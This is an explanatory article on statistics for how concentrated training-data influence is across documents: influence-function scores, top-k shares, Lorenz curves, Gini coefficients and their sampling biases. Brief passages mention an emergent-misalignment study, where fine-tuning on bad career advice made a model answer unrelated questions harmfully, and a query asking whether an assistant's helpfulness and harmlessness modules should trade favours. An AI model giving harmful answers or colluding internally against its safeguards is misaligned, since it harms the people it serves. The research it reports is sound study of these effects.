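# Measuring How Concentrated Training-Data Influence Is Across Documents

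## What influence scores are and what a concentration statistic summarises

Training-data attribution methods link a machine-learning model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. For a given output of a language model, an attribution method assigns each training document an influence score, which estimates how much the document raised or lowered the probability of that output. There can be millions of these scores. A concentration statistic summarises them in a single number that measures how unevenly influence is spread across the documents, much as economists summarise a list of incomes with a measure of inequality.

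Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) asks whether a typical response splices together a handful of training examples or is influenced by millions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two extremes for a model answering a mathematics question. At one extreme, a few documents that contain the worked answer contribute heavily, while most others contribute almost nothing. At the other, a broad range of loosely related documents each contribute a little, and the same documents help with many different questions.

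How concentrated influence is affects what people can do with the scores. Suppose a developer finds that a model gives some piece of dangerous advice. If a dozen documents account for most of the influence, the developer can read them all, trace their sources and try training without them. If the influence is spread across three million documents, the top dozen are only a small sample, and deleting them would probably change the behaviour very little. The developer would then have to filter whole categories of text or work on the model itself. Concentration also matters for paying authors for their contribution to an output, because a short list of payees makes sense only if a few documents account for most of the influence.

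### The score and its formula

A query is the prompt and output whose origins someone wants to trace. A document's influence score is an estimate of how much adding one copy of the document to the training data would change the log-probability of the query's output, given its prompt. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A score of 1 corresponds to multiplying the probability of the whole output by e (about 2.72), a score of 0.1 to raising it by about 10.5 percent, and a score of −0.1 to lowering it by about 9.5 percent.

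Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every document. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate it from the model that already exists. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the technique up to large language models. Written for a single added copy, their formula is:

s(z) ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

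Here z is the training document and s(z) is its score. N is the number of documents in the training set, so 1/N is the weight of one copy. θ is the trained model's parameters. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document, which is the negative log-probability it assigns to the document's text, and f(θ) is the log-probability of the query's output. ∇ denotes a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and the raised T marks a dot product between two such lists. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a matrix describing how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that guarantees G + λI can be inverted.

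The calculation runs from right to left. The document's gradient gives the direction in which its loss rises, and the minus sign reverses it. The inverted matrix turns that direction into an estimated shift of the parameters, with larger moves where the loss is flat and smaller ones where it is steep. The dot product with ∇f converts the shift into a change in the output's log-probability. If the shift lowers the log-probability, the score is negative, and in practice many scores are. A later section covers how negative scores affect the statistics.

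G is too large to store or invert for a model with billions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and stores a compact description of each.

### How far to trust a single score

The classical derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Adding λ makes the formula computable, but the score then approximates a different counterfactual, in which the document gets extra weight and the model is penalised for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. Grosse and colleagues validated their estimates against this counterfactual because retraining would have taken too much compute, and they left open how well it matches real training.

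Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that retraining on identical data gives a different model each time, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. A document therefore affects a distribution of possible models. In a small regression task, they found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A score that measures only the average change would miss most of this effect.

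Older attribution methods have done poorly when tested against actual retraining. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) trained models with random subsets of the data left out and compared the actual losses with those that attribution methods predicted. On an image classifier with 1 percent of the data removed, existing methods reached a correlation of 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, they did no better than guessing. The comparison was hard for the older methods, including EK-FAC, because it concerned one particular training run and not the average over many. Ilyas and Engstrom's own method computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training process, and it reached 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two tasks. But it requires more computation for every additional query, and it needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small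 changes in the data.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a different check on small language models trained from scratch. They removed every sentence containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, confirmed by retraining that the model no longer learned it, and then looked at whether influence scores picked out the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the construction or fact. This is some evidence that the top of a ranking can be trusted, but much weaker evidence that the sizes of the scores are accurate. Concentration statistics depend on those sizes, so an error that inflates a few scores will look like concentration.

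### The assumption that scores add up

A document's share of the influence, such as 40 percent, is its score divided by the total, which is meaningful only if scores can be added. The influence formula is linear in the document's gradient, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining.

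Near-duplicates show the problem most clearly. Two almost identical documents may each have a high score, yet adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one, so the sum counts the same contribution twice. When duplicates are removed, the sum instead underestimates their combined effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact effect for linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. If a data point appears c times, and each copy has leverage h (a measure, between 0 and 1, of how strongly a point pulls the fitted line towards itself), then removing all c copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.2, this is 2.4/0.4, or 6, whereas adding the three individual effects would give 3, even if each were measured perfectly. The sum is too low because the remaining copies keep the line near its original position, and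 the line moves most when the last copy is removed.

Removing a group of training points can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. Hu and colleagues give an example in which removing either of two points moves a prediction in the same direction, but removing both moves it less than removing one of them alone.

How much this matters in practice depends on the group. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training points, and retrained simple classifiers without each group. The summed scores ranked the groups' effects almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes of those effects were often badly off and usually too small. Later work, which includes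 neural networks, is less favourable to the plain sum. Across six combinations of dataset and model, Heo and colleagues' estimates tracked the results of retraining substantially better once they added a term for interactions between pairs of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom found that even exact scores, which predicted the effect of removing a random 1 percent of the training data almost perfectly, became less accurate as the removed fraction rose towards 20 percent.

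So a share of 40 percent means that a document's estimated influence is 40 percent of the summed estimates, each of which assumes that the rest of the training data is unchanged. Only a removal test can show whether deleting the document would undo 40 percent of any effect.

### Two scans of pretraining data

Most of what researchers know about how concentrated influence is in large language models comes from two scans. A scan is the set of training documents that researchers have scored, usually a small sample of the training data.

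| | Grosse and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters | 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (Cohere's Command R series) |
| Documents scored | Over 5 million at first, then at least 10 million | 5 million, about 2.5 billion tokens |
| Length of each | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Queries | A varied set, including factual completions, mathematics, code and role-play | 40 reasoning and 40 factual questions for each model |
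| Unit of the score | Nats | Nats per nat of information in the output |

A token is a word or part of a word, so a "document" in both scans is a passage of perhaps a page. A book of 100,000 tokens would count as nearly 200 documents, so influence concentrated in that one book could look widely spread.

Both teams used EK-FAC and counted only the parameters in the multilayer-perceptron layers, leaving out attention. Both also traced influence only to pretraining text, although many of the outputs came from models that had been further trained as assistants. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as showing how the model first became able to give a response, not why the finished assistant gave it.

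Grosse and colleagues also tried a search that took less compute, first picking the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This works reasonably well for finding striking examples but poorly for a concentration statistic, because it leaves out the many ordinary documents that belong in the total. Their unfiltered scan includes those documents. Ruis and colleagues sampled documents from the whole course of pretraining, in roughly the proportions of the training data.

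*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes searching an entire corpus of more than 160 billion tokens, rather than a sample, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that this method rescales gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones cannot dominate, which turns the score into a measure of similarity. Shares of these scores are therefore not shares of an estimated change in log-probability, and the rescaling suppresses some of the unevenness that a concentration statistic is meant to measure.

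### Shares, rankings and the Lorenz curve

Ten hypothetical documents have influence scores of 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, in thousandths of a nat, for a total of 100. If the scores were additive, training on a second copy of all ten would raise the output's log-probability by 0.1 nats.

A document's share is its score divided by the total of the scores counted, so the first document has a share of 40 percent and the last a share of 1 percent. The ranking lists the documents from the highest score to the lowest. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so the factor 1/N in the formula cancels, and so does the division by information content that Ruis and colleagues applied to each query. Shares therefore don't show the absolute level of influence. An output with ten weak contributors can have exactly the same shares as one with ten strong ones, so a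 concentration figure should be reported with the total.

The Lorenz curve shows all the shares at once. It plots the cumulative share of influence against the cumulative fraction of documents, with the documents ordered from lowest score to highest.

| Rank | Score | Documents so far | Influence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 9 | 2 | 20% | 3% |
| 8 | 3 | 30% | 6% |
| 7 | 4 | 40% | 10% |
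| 6 | 5 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts at the bottom left corner and rises slowly at first, reaching only 15 percent after five of the ten documents. It then steepens, and the last document takes it from 60 percent to 100 percent, at the top right corner.

Ten equal scores would give a straight diagonal, the line of equal shares, and the further the curve falls below that line, the more concentrated the influence. The slope of each segment is the document's score divided by the average score, which here is 10. The gap between the curve and the diagonal therefore widens across below-average documents and narrows across above-average ones. The segments for the two documents that score exactly 10 are parallel to the diagonal, so the gap stays at its maximum of 40 percentage points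 from 60 to 80 percent of the way across.

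## Computing the share held by the top documents

The simplest concentration statistic is the top-k share, the part of the total influence that comes from the k highest-scoring documents. To compute it, sort the scores from highest to lowest, add up the first k, and divide by the total of all the scores counted:

top-k share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here s₁ is the highest score, s₂ the next highest, and n the number of documents counted. In the running example of ten documents, the top one holds 40 percent of the influence, and the top three hold (40 + 20 + 10)/100, or 70 percent. The Lorenz curve shows that the lowest seven documents hold 30 percent, which also leaves 70 percent for the top three.

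A program can scan millions of documents without a full sort by keeping a running total and a list of the k highest scores so far. The total must include every document that counts, not only those on the list. In the example, dividing by the top five documents' sum of 85 would put the first document's share at 47 percent instead of 40.

If all n documents had equal scores, the top k would hold k/n of the influence, so a share means little without n. A document with 40 percent of the influence has four times an equal share in a scan of ten documents and 400,000 times an equal share in a scan of a million.

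### A fixed number or a percentage

The value of k can be a fixed number of documents, such as 100, or a percentage of them, such as 1 percent. A fixed number is useful for measuring how much of the influence comes from as many documents as a person could check. A percentage is better for comparing scans of different sizes. Suppose a larger scan contains twenty documents, with each score in the example appearing twice. The top document's share falls from 40 to 20 percent, although influence is spread just as unevenly. The top 10 percent is now two documents, which together still hold 40 percent.

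Percentages make long lists sound short. In a scan of 5 million passages, the top 1 percent is 50,000 passages, or more than 25 million tokens at 512 tokens each. Even if those passages held half of the influence, there would be too many to read.

### A percentage of which documents

Now suppose we add ten documents to the scan of ten, all scoring zero or below, and still count only positive scores in the total. The top 10 percent of all twenty documents is two documents, which hold 60 percent of the total, while the top 10 percent of the documents with positive scores is one document, which holds 40 percent. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell which one a report means if it says only "the top 10 percent".

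Readers can convert between the two if the report also gives p, the fraction of documents with positive scores. The top q percent of the whole scan is the same group as the top q/p percent of the positive documents, if q/p is at most 100. In the example, p is one half, so the top 10 percent of the scan is the top 20 percent of the positive documents.

The fraction p can differ from one query to the next, so the top 5 percent of positive documents may be 100,000 documents for one query and 150,000 for another. To check whether this affected their comparison of reasoning and factual questions, Ruis and colleagues plotted influence against both the percentile and the number of documents. The results were similar.

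### Published figures

Grosse and colleagues (2023) and Ruis and colleagues (2024) each published the share of influence held by the top documents in their scan of pretraining data. Two papers from 2026 add figures for smaller models.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origins of an induction head, a component that helps a language model continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. They scored about a million training samples from the period when the head formed. The scores estimate influence on the head itself, not on the log-probability of an output.

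*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to influence functions. It learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on random subsets of the data. It then computes scores for individual examples from the subsets' effects, with a penalty that pushes most scores to exactly zero.

| Source | Influence on | Top group | Share held |
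|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Outputs of a 22-billion-parameter model | Top 1% of all passages scanned | 12–52% of positive influence, depending on the query |
| Ruis and colleagues | Answers from 7- and 35-billion-parameter models | Top 5% of documents with positive scores | 20% of positive influence, given as an example |
| Chen and colleagues | An induction head in a 14-million-parameter model | Top 10% of samples, counting positive scores only | Up to 50% |
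| Dagli and colleagues, fine-tuning | Outputs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on one of three instruction datasets | Top 10% of examples | 80%, 82% and 90% |
| Dagli and colleagues, pretraining | Outputs of four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters | Top 10% of examples | 100% |

The first two rows can be put on roughly the same base if we suppose that half of the documents in Ruis and colleagues' scan had positive scores. The top 1 percent of the scan would then be the top 2 percent of the positive documents. In their example, the top 5 percent of positive documents hold 20 percent of the influence, so the top 2 percent, which are the highest-scoring two fifths of that group, must hold between 8 and 20 percent. This range overlaps only the lower end of the 12 to 52 percent that Grosse and colleagues found. Both teams also doubt that the sum of positive scores is the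 right total to divide by, because negative scores may cancel much of it (discussed in a later section).

Documents can hold a large share of the influence without being indispensable. While the induction head was forming, Chen and colleagues masked the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring samples, about a tenth of those they had scored. This delayed or weakened the head, whereas masking the same number of random samples made almost no difference. But the head eventually reached about the same strength as in the models that had seen extra copies of high-scoring samples. When they masked a random 95 percent of the samples, the head still developed to some extent. They concluded that the head comes from the training data as a whole and that the high-scoring samples mainly affect how fast it forms. The masking covered only part of training, so similar samples seen later may also have helped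 the head recover.

The figures from Dagli and colleagues are the highest in the table, but they are weak evidence that influence is so concentrated. In pretraining, their method gave a typical query only 53 to 56 non-zero scores out of more than a million, so the top 60 documents would hold all of the influence. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty enforces this sparsity. In the three fine-tuning datasets, 60 to 68 percent of the scores were zero, which also raises the top share. The scores also have limited accuracy. When the researchers used them to predict how models trained on different subsets would respond, the correlation with the actual responses was between 0.11 and 0.16 in pretraining and between 0.10 and 0.19 in fine-tuning, even though the method outperformed the alternatives they tested on pretraining.

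A fourth fine-tuning dataset, SafeRLHF, shows why the base matters. Dagli and colleagues report that 68 percent of its scores are zero and that the top 10 percent of examples hold 18 percent of the influence. But if only 32 percent of examples have any influence, the top 10 percent of all examples make up 10/32 of that group and must hold at least 31 percent of the total. Either the 18 percent has a different base or one of the numbers is wrong. The same check works on any published share, which should be at least the size of the top group divided by the fraction of documents with non-zero scores.

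### Relative share and absolute influence

A document can have a large share of very little influence. Suppose the scores for a second query add up to 0.02 nats, and one document accounts for 0.01 of that. Its share is 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for the top document in the running example. But adding a copy of it would raise the log-probability of the output by only 0.01 nats, compared with 0.04 in the running example. The document with the smaller share therefore has the larger absolute effect on its output.

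Grosse and colleagues based their main conclusion about concentration on the absolute sizes of the scores. For eight queries to their 52-billion-parameter model, they plotted the 500 highest scores from a scan of more than 5 million passages. No passage scored above 1, which would multiply the output's probability by more than e, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The outputs' information content, defined as the negative of their log-probability, was far more than 1 nat. For an output with 50 nats of information, a score of 0.1 is only 0.2 percent of the total. They inferred that the model had learned these outputs from many passages collectively and not from one or a handful. However, they thought their scan had probably missed some passages with even higher scores.

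Their top shares alone could not have supported this inference. A query's positive influence can look highly concentrated, with the top 1 percent of passages holding 52 percent of it, even if none of those passages has much effect individually.

The absolute size of influence scores also varies between models. One query was a question to an AI assistant about whether its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules should trade favours. A highly ranked passage for the 810-million-parameter model scored 0.681, enough to almost double the probability of the response. The top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126, enough to raise it by about 13 percent. If every document's score fell by the same factor, the share held by the top documents would not change.

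In Ruis and colleagues' larger model, the top documents held a higher share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This does not necessarily mean that the model relied more heavily on a few documents when it reasoned, because the total influence per nat of information in the answer was usually lower for reasoning questions at every point in the ranking. The absolute figures suggest that individual documents usually mattered less for reasoning, and that factual questions had more documents with strong influence, including many further down the ranking. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this is because web pages and news, which dominate the pretraining data, are more likely to help with facts than with reasoning.

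They also warn that the difference in shares may be noise. The reasoning question whose scores fell most steeply with rank asked for the slope of a line, but its top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse.

### What a single value of k hides

A top-k share does not depend on how influence is divided within the top k documents or among the rest. Which of two queries has the higher share can therefore change with k. We can compare the running example with a second list of ten scores that also add up to 100: 30, 30, 30, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

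| k | Running example | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The running example is more concentrated if k is 1, and the second list is more concentrated if k is 3. If k is 2, they look equally concentrated. A researcher who chooses k after seeing the scores can choose which query appears more concentrated.

Differences outside the top group can also matter in practice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Retraining without the most influential fifth of the examples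 lowered this to about 40 percent, while retraining without the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

Paulo and colleagues point out that these results could also come from a dataset with a few unusual examples at each end and a large, uniform middle. So they sorted the examples by estimated influence, split them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate tended to rise with estimated influence across the whole ranking, though not at every step. The lowest group produced a rate about 20 percentage points below that of a random tenth of the data, and the highest group produced a rate about 20 points above it. This experiment tests the order of the scores, not their sizes, so it does not give a top share. But it shows that the middle of a ranking can contain real differences, which a figure for the top 1 percent would leave out.

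Plotting the top-k share for every k from 1 to n avoids relying on a single k. Ruis and colleagues published such curves for their questions, and Dagli and colleagues did the same for image classifiers. If one query's curve is above another's at every k, the first query is more concentrated whichever k is used. If the curves cross, which query is more concentrated depends on k, and the plot shows where the order changes. In a scan of millions of documents, k should be on a logarithmic scale, since otherwise the first thousand documents are too close to the left edge to read. If there is room for only a few numbers, the shares for the top 1, 100 and 10,000 documents, together with the total influence in nats, preserve much more of the curve than any one of them alone. A power law fitted to the highest scores can also summarize part of the curve, but only over the range where it fits.

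## Computing and reading the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient reduces the whole Lorenz curve to one number, without requiring a choice of k. For non-negative scores, it is twice the area between the curve and the line of equal shares. Equal scores give a Gini of 0. If one document out of millions has all the influence, the curve stays at zero until the last document, and the Gini is close to 1. Negative scores, covered in a later section, can push the Gini outside the range from 0 to 1.

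In the running example, the area under the Lorenz curve consists of ten strips, each a tenth of the plot wide. Each strip's area is its width times the average of the heights at its two ends, and the ten areas add up to 0.235. The area under the line of equal shares is 0.5. The area between the line and the curve is therefore 0.265, and the Gini coefficient is twice that, or 0.53.

The Gini can also be defined without the curve, as the average absolute difference between the scores of two randomly chosen documents, divided by twice the average score. The same document can be chosen twice. In the example, the average difference is 10.6 and the average score is 10, so the Gini is again 10.6/20, or 0.53.

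Comparing every pair of documents in a scan of 5 million would take about 12.5 trillion subtractions. Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, gives the standard shortcut, which only requires sorting the scores:

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n · total) − (n + 1)/n

Here x₁ is the lowest score and xₙ the highest, the reverse of the order used for top-k shares. Documents with tied scores can go in any order. In the example, the sum in brackets is 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4 + 5×5 + 6×5 + 7×10 + 8×10 + 9×20 + 10×40 = 815, so the Gini is 1,630/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.53.

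### Dividing by n or by n − 1

This formula never reaches 1. Its maximum is (n − 1)/n, as Louail and Barthelemy (2017) show in *Headphones on the wire*, a study of how people divide their listening between songs. If one of ten documents has all the influence, the Gini is 0.9.

Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this ceiling and raises the example's Gini to 0.589. It has the same effect as leaving out the pairs that compare a document with itself. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) attributes the adjustment to Jasso (1979), Deltas (2003) and Davidson (2009). In *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (2025), de la Peña, Yao and Zou prefer the adjusted version because it is a less biased estimate of the Gini for the larger population a sample came from.

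The two versions differ only in the seventh decimal place in a scan of 5 million documents, but the choice matters for short lists, such as the scores of the top 20 documents. An advantage of the unadjusted version is that it stays at 0.53 when the whole list is duplicated, while the adjusted version falls from 0.589 to 0.558. The rest of this section uses the unadjusted version except where it describes sampling bias.

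### What changes the Gini

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of how much of a list's total comes from a few of its numbers. They proposed six properties that such a measure should have, and only the Gini coefficient had all six. For example, it falls when influence moves from a higher-scoring document to a lower-scoring one without reversing their order, and it does not depend on the unit of the scores.

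The Gini coefficient also falls when every score rises by the same amount. Adding 10 to each score in the running example halves the Gini to 0.265, because the differences stay the same while the average doubles. An estimation error that shifts every score by the same amount can therefore change the Gini without changing the ranking.

A change to a single score has an effect that depends on the document's rank. Inoua derives this for the average difference between scores, and the same steps give a result for the Gini itself. Raising the score of the document in position i, counted from the lowest, by a small amount d changes the Gini by about

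(d / total) × [(2i − n − 1)/n − G]

The Gini in the example is 0.530. Adding one unit to the top document's score raises it to 0.534, while adding one unit to the bottom document's score instead lowers it to 0.516, a change about four times as large. Small errors in the scores of the many weakly influential documents can therefore add up.

When influence moves from one document to another, the formula makes the change in the Gini depend on how many ranks apart they are. Moving one unit from the 40th percentile to the 60th changes the Gini by as much as moving it from the 79th to the 99th. At least for such transfers, this supports Inoua, who rejects economists' frequent claim that the Gini is too sensitive to the middle of a distribution.

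The Gini can also rank lists when top-k shares don't settle which is more concentrated, but its ranking may not suit the reader's purpose. The second list in the previous section (30, 30, 30, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1) has a higher Gini than the running example, 0.61 against 0.53, even though its top document has 30 percent of the influence rather than 40. The Gini would therefore mislead someone looking for a single decisive document.

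### Weak response to the extreme tail

Inoua's main objection is that very different distributions can have the same Gini. In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding a score falls by a constant factor with each extra unit, so very large scores are extremely rare. They are much more common in a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a) and a is the tail exponent. Yet any exponential distribution has a Gini of 0.5, and so does a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, which has infinite variance.

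The Lorenz curves of the two distributions show how they differ:

| Group of documents | Share if scores are exponential | Share if scores are Pareto, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Top 1% | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Top 10% | 33% | 46% |
| Bottom 50% | 15% | 21% |

The top 1 percent of documents hold almost four times as much influence in the Pareto case. But the bottom half also holds more, and the two differences cancel in the Gini. In a scan of 5 million documents, the top 0.01 percent is 500 documents, few enough for a team to read. Those documents could hold 0.1 percent of the influence or 4.6 percent, which matters a great deal to that team, but the Gini is the same in both cases.

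Inoua concludes that the Gini underestimates inequality when tails are heavy, and proposes dividing the variance by the average squared score instead. This measure and a closely related statistic in the next section both give more weight to the largest scores. The Gini is still useful for measuring unevenness across the whole list, but it is not a substitute for a top-k share.

### Bias when tails are heavy

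A scan is a sample, so its Gini is also an estimate of the Gini of the full training data. When influence is heavy-tailed, this estimate is usually too low. *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, 2017) simulated samples of different sizes from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.1 and a true Gini of 0.833. It averaged the adjusted sample Gini over 100 million samples of each size.

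| Observations in each sample | Average sample Gini | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 0.122 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 0.058 |
| 1 million | 0.790 | 0.043 |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 0.031 |

Much of the total in such a distribution comes from rare, very large values. Most samples contain too few of these values, so they look more equal than the population. For this reason alone, the Gini coefficients from scans of 1,000 and 10 million documents in the same training data could differ by 0.09.

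Larger samples improve the estimates only slowly. Fontanari and colleagues prove that when the tail exponent a is between 1 and 2, the spread of the estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(a − 1)/a), where n is the sample size. Halving the spread takes about eight times as many observations if a is 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many if a is 1.1, compared with four times as many if the variance is finite.

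The direction of the bias depends on the distribution. De la Peña and colleagues derived an exact formula for the average sample Gini, which confirms the downward bias for Pareto data and shows that it is worse for smaller samples and smaller tail exponents. The formula gives no bias for gamma distributions, a family that includes the exponential. But *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) shows that mixing several gamma distributions makes the usual estimate too high. Influence scores may well follow such a mixture, with different distributions for relevant and irrelevant documents, so we can't assume the direction of the bias without looking at the scores.

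If the scores follow a Pareto distribution, fitting the tail exponent by maximum likelihood and converting it to a Gini works far better than computing the ordinary sample Gini (a later section gives the conversion). Fontanari and colleagues calculate that, for a tail exponent of 1.2, the sample Gini needs at least 80 million observations to be as likely to fall within 0.02 of the true value as this method is with 100. De la Peña and colleagues instead use the fitted exponent to estimate the sample Gini's bias and subtract it, which reduced the bias in their tests with 20 and 50 observations. Both methods assume that the whole list is Pareto. In a scan of training data, a power law probably describes only the highest scores at best, so neither method can be applied as is to the full list.

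### Zeros push the Gini towards 1

Suppose that a fraction s of the scores are exactly zero. The Lorenz curve then stays at the bottom of the plot until it has passed all of those documents. From there it can be no higher than a straight line to the top right corner, because its slope never decreases. The area under the curve is therefore at most (1 − s)/2, and the Gini is at least s. If G₊ is the Gini of the non-zero scores alone, the exact relationship is:

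G = s + (1 − s)G₊

Adding ten documents with scores of zero to the running example raises the Gini from 0.53 to 0.765. Adding 90 raises it to 0.953, and adding 990 raises it to 0.995. The same ten documents have all the influence in every case. A researcher who scans more irrelevant text will therefore find a higher Gini for the same query, and setting negative scores to zero has the same effect.

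Switching to another inequality measure may not remove the sensitivity to added zeros. Hurley and Rickard prove that a measure must rise when zeros are added if it falls when influence moves from higher to lower scores, does not depend on the unit, and stays the same when the whole list is duplicated. They consider this rise desirable because a list with more zeros is sparser, but it is less desirable if the number of zeros depends on how much text someone chose to scan.

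One way to avoid this problem is to convert the Gini into a number of documents. Louail and Barthelemy calculate how many equal scores, with all the others negligible, would give the observed Gini. This number is n(1 − G), which they round down to a whole number. In the running example, it is 10 × 0.47, or 4.7 documents before rounding. With 90 zero scores added, it is 100 × 0.047, which is still 4.7.

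Scores from influence functions are rarely exactly zero, but a similar check works for small scores. If the lowest-scoring fraction s of documents holds a share r of the influence, the Gini is at least s − r, the gap between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal at that point. In Grosse and colleagues' scan, the top 1 percent of passages held 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. With negative scores set to zero, the Gini must therefore be at least 0.11 for the query at the low end of that range and 0.51 for the query at the high end. If half of the passages had negative scores, the zeros alone would make every query's Gini at least 0.5, hiding much of the difference between queries.

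### Published values for influence scores

In June 2026, Dagli and colleagues published Gini coefficients for their STRIDE scores. The penalty that makes most of these scores zero also raises the Gini, whatever the true pattern of influence. The last column below shows the zero-fraction check.

| Model or dataset | Non-zero scores for the median query | Examples scored | Published Gini | Minimum Gini given the zeros |
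|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 286 million parameters | 54 | Over 1 million | 0.9883 | Above 0.9999 |
| Pretraining, 537 million | 53 | Over 1 million | 0.9946 | Above 0.9999 |
| Pretraining, 897 million | 56 | Over 1 million | 0.9969 | Above 0.9999 |
| Pretraining, 1.38 billion | 56 | Over 1 million | 0.9982 | Above 0.9999 |
| Fine-tuning, FLAN | 32,873 | 100,000 | 0.7964 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 16,732 | 51,760 | 0.8895 | 0.68 |
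| Fine-tuning, Tulu | 36,014 | 100,000 | 0.7825 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning, SafeRLHF | 80,672 | 251,963 | 0.1184 | 0.68 |

All four pretraining values are too low. With 54 non-zero scores, a Gini of 0.9883 is possible only if the list has at most about 4,600 examples. Averaging over queries cannot explain the discrepancy, because the average Gini must be at least the average fraction of zeros, which Dagli and colleagues list as 1.0000.

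The pretraining Gini values rise with model size, but this is not evidence that model size affects how concentrated influence is, because the larger models also had more training data. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap between the Gini and 1 shrinks by a factor of 6.5, from 0.0117 to 0.0018, while the training data grows by a factor of 6.7, from 2.7 billion to 18.2 billion tokens. The number of non-zero scores barely changes, and adding zeros to the list of scores would produce the same trend.

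FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu pass the zero-fraction check. A stricter check combines the zero fraction s with C, the share held by the top 10 percent of examples, and requires the Gini to be at least 0.9 − (1 − C)(1 − s). The published top shares give a minimum of 0.84 for FLAN and 0.82 for Tulu, slightly above their published Ginis. Both published values could still be correct if queries vary widely, because the stricter minimum holds for each query but not exactly for averages across queries.

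SafeRLHF fails by a wide margin, since a list with 68 percent zeros cannot have a Gini of 0.118. The paper's appendix defines the fraction of zeros, the Gini and the top share over the same list of scores, one per training example, so the published columns cannot all follow those definitions. The number of non-zero scores agrees with the fraction of zeros, so the Gini is more likely to be wrong. It may cover only the non-zero scores for this dataset, although the appendix doesn't mention such a restriction. The Gini of the full list would then be 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.118, or about 0.72, much closer to the values for the other three datasets. That would also explain SafeRLHF's impossibly low top share, discussed in the previous section.

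## Computing the effective number of contributing documents

Other concentration statistics can be converted into an effective number of documents, just as the Gini coefficient in the running example corresponds to 4.7 equal documents. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) describes the method for ecologists, who count species instead of documents. The method is to calculate the statistic for the real list, then find the number of items, D, that would give the same value if all of them had equal shares.

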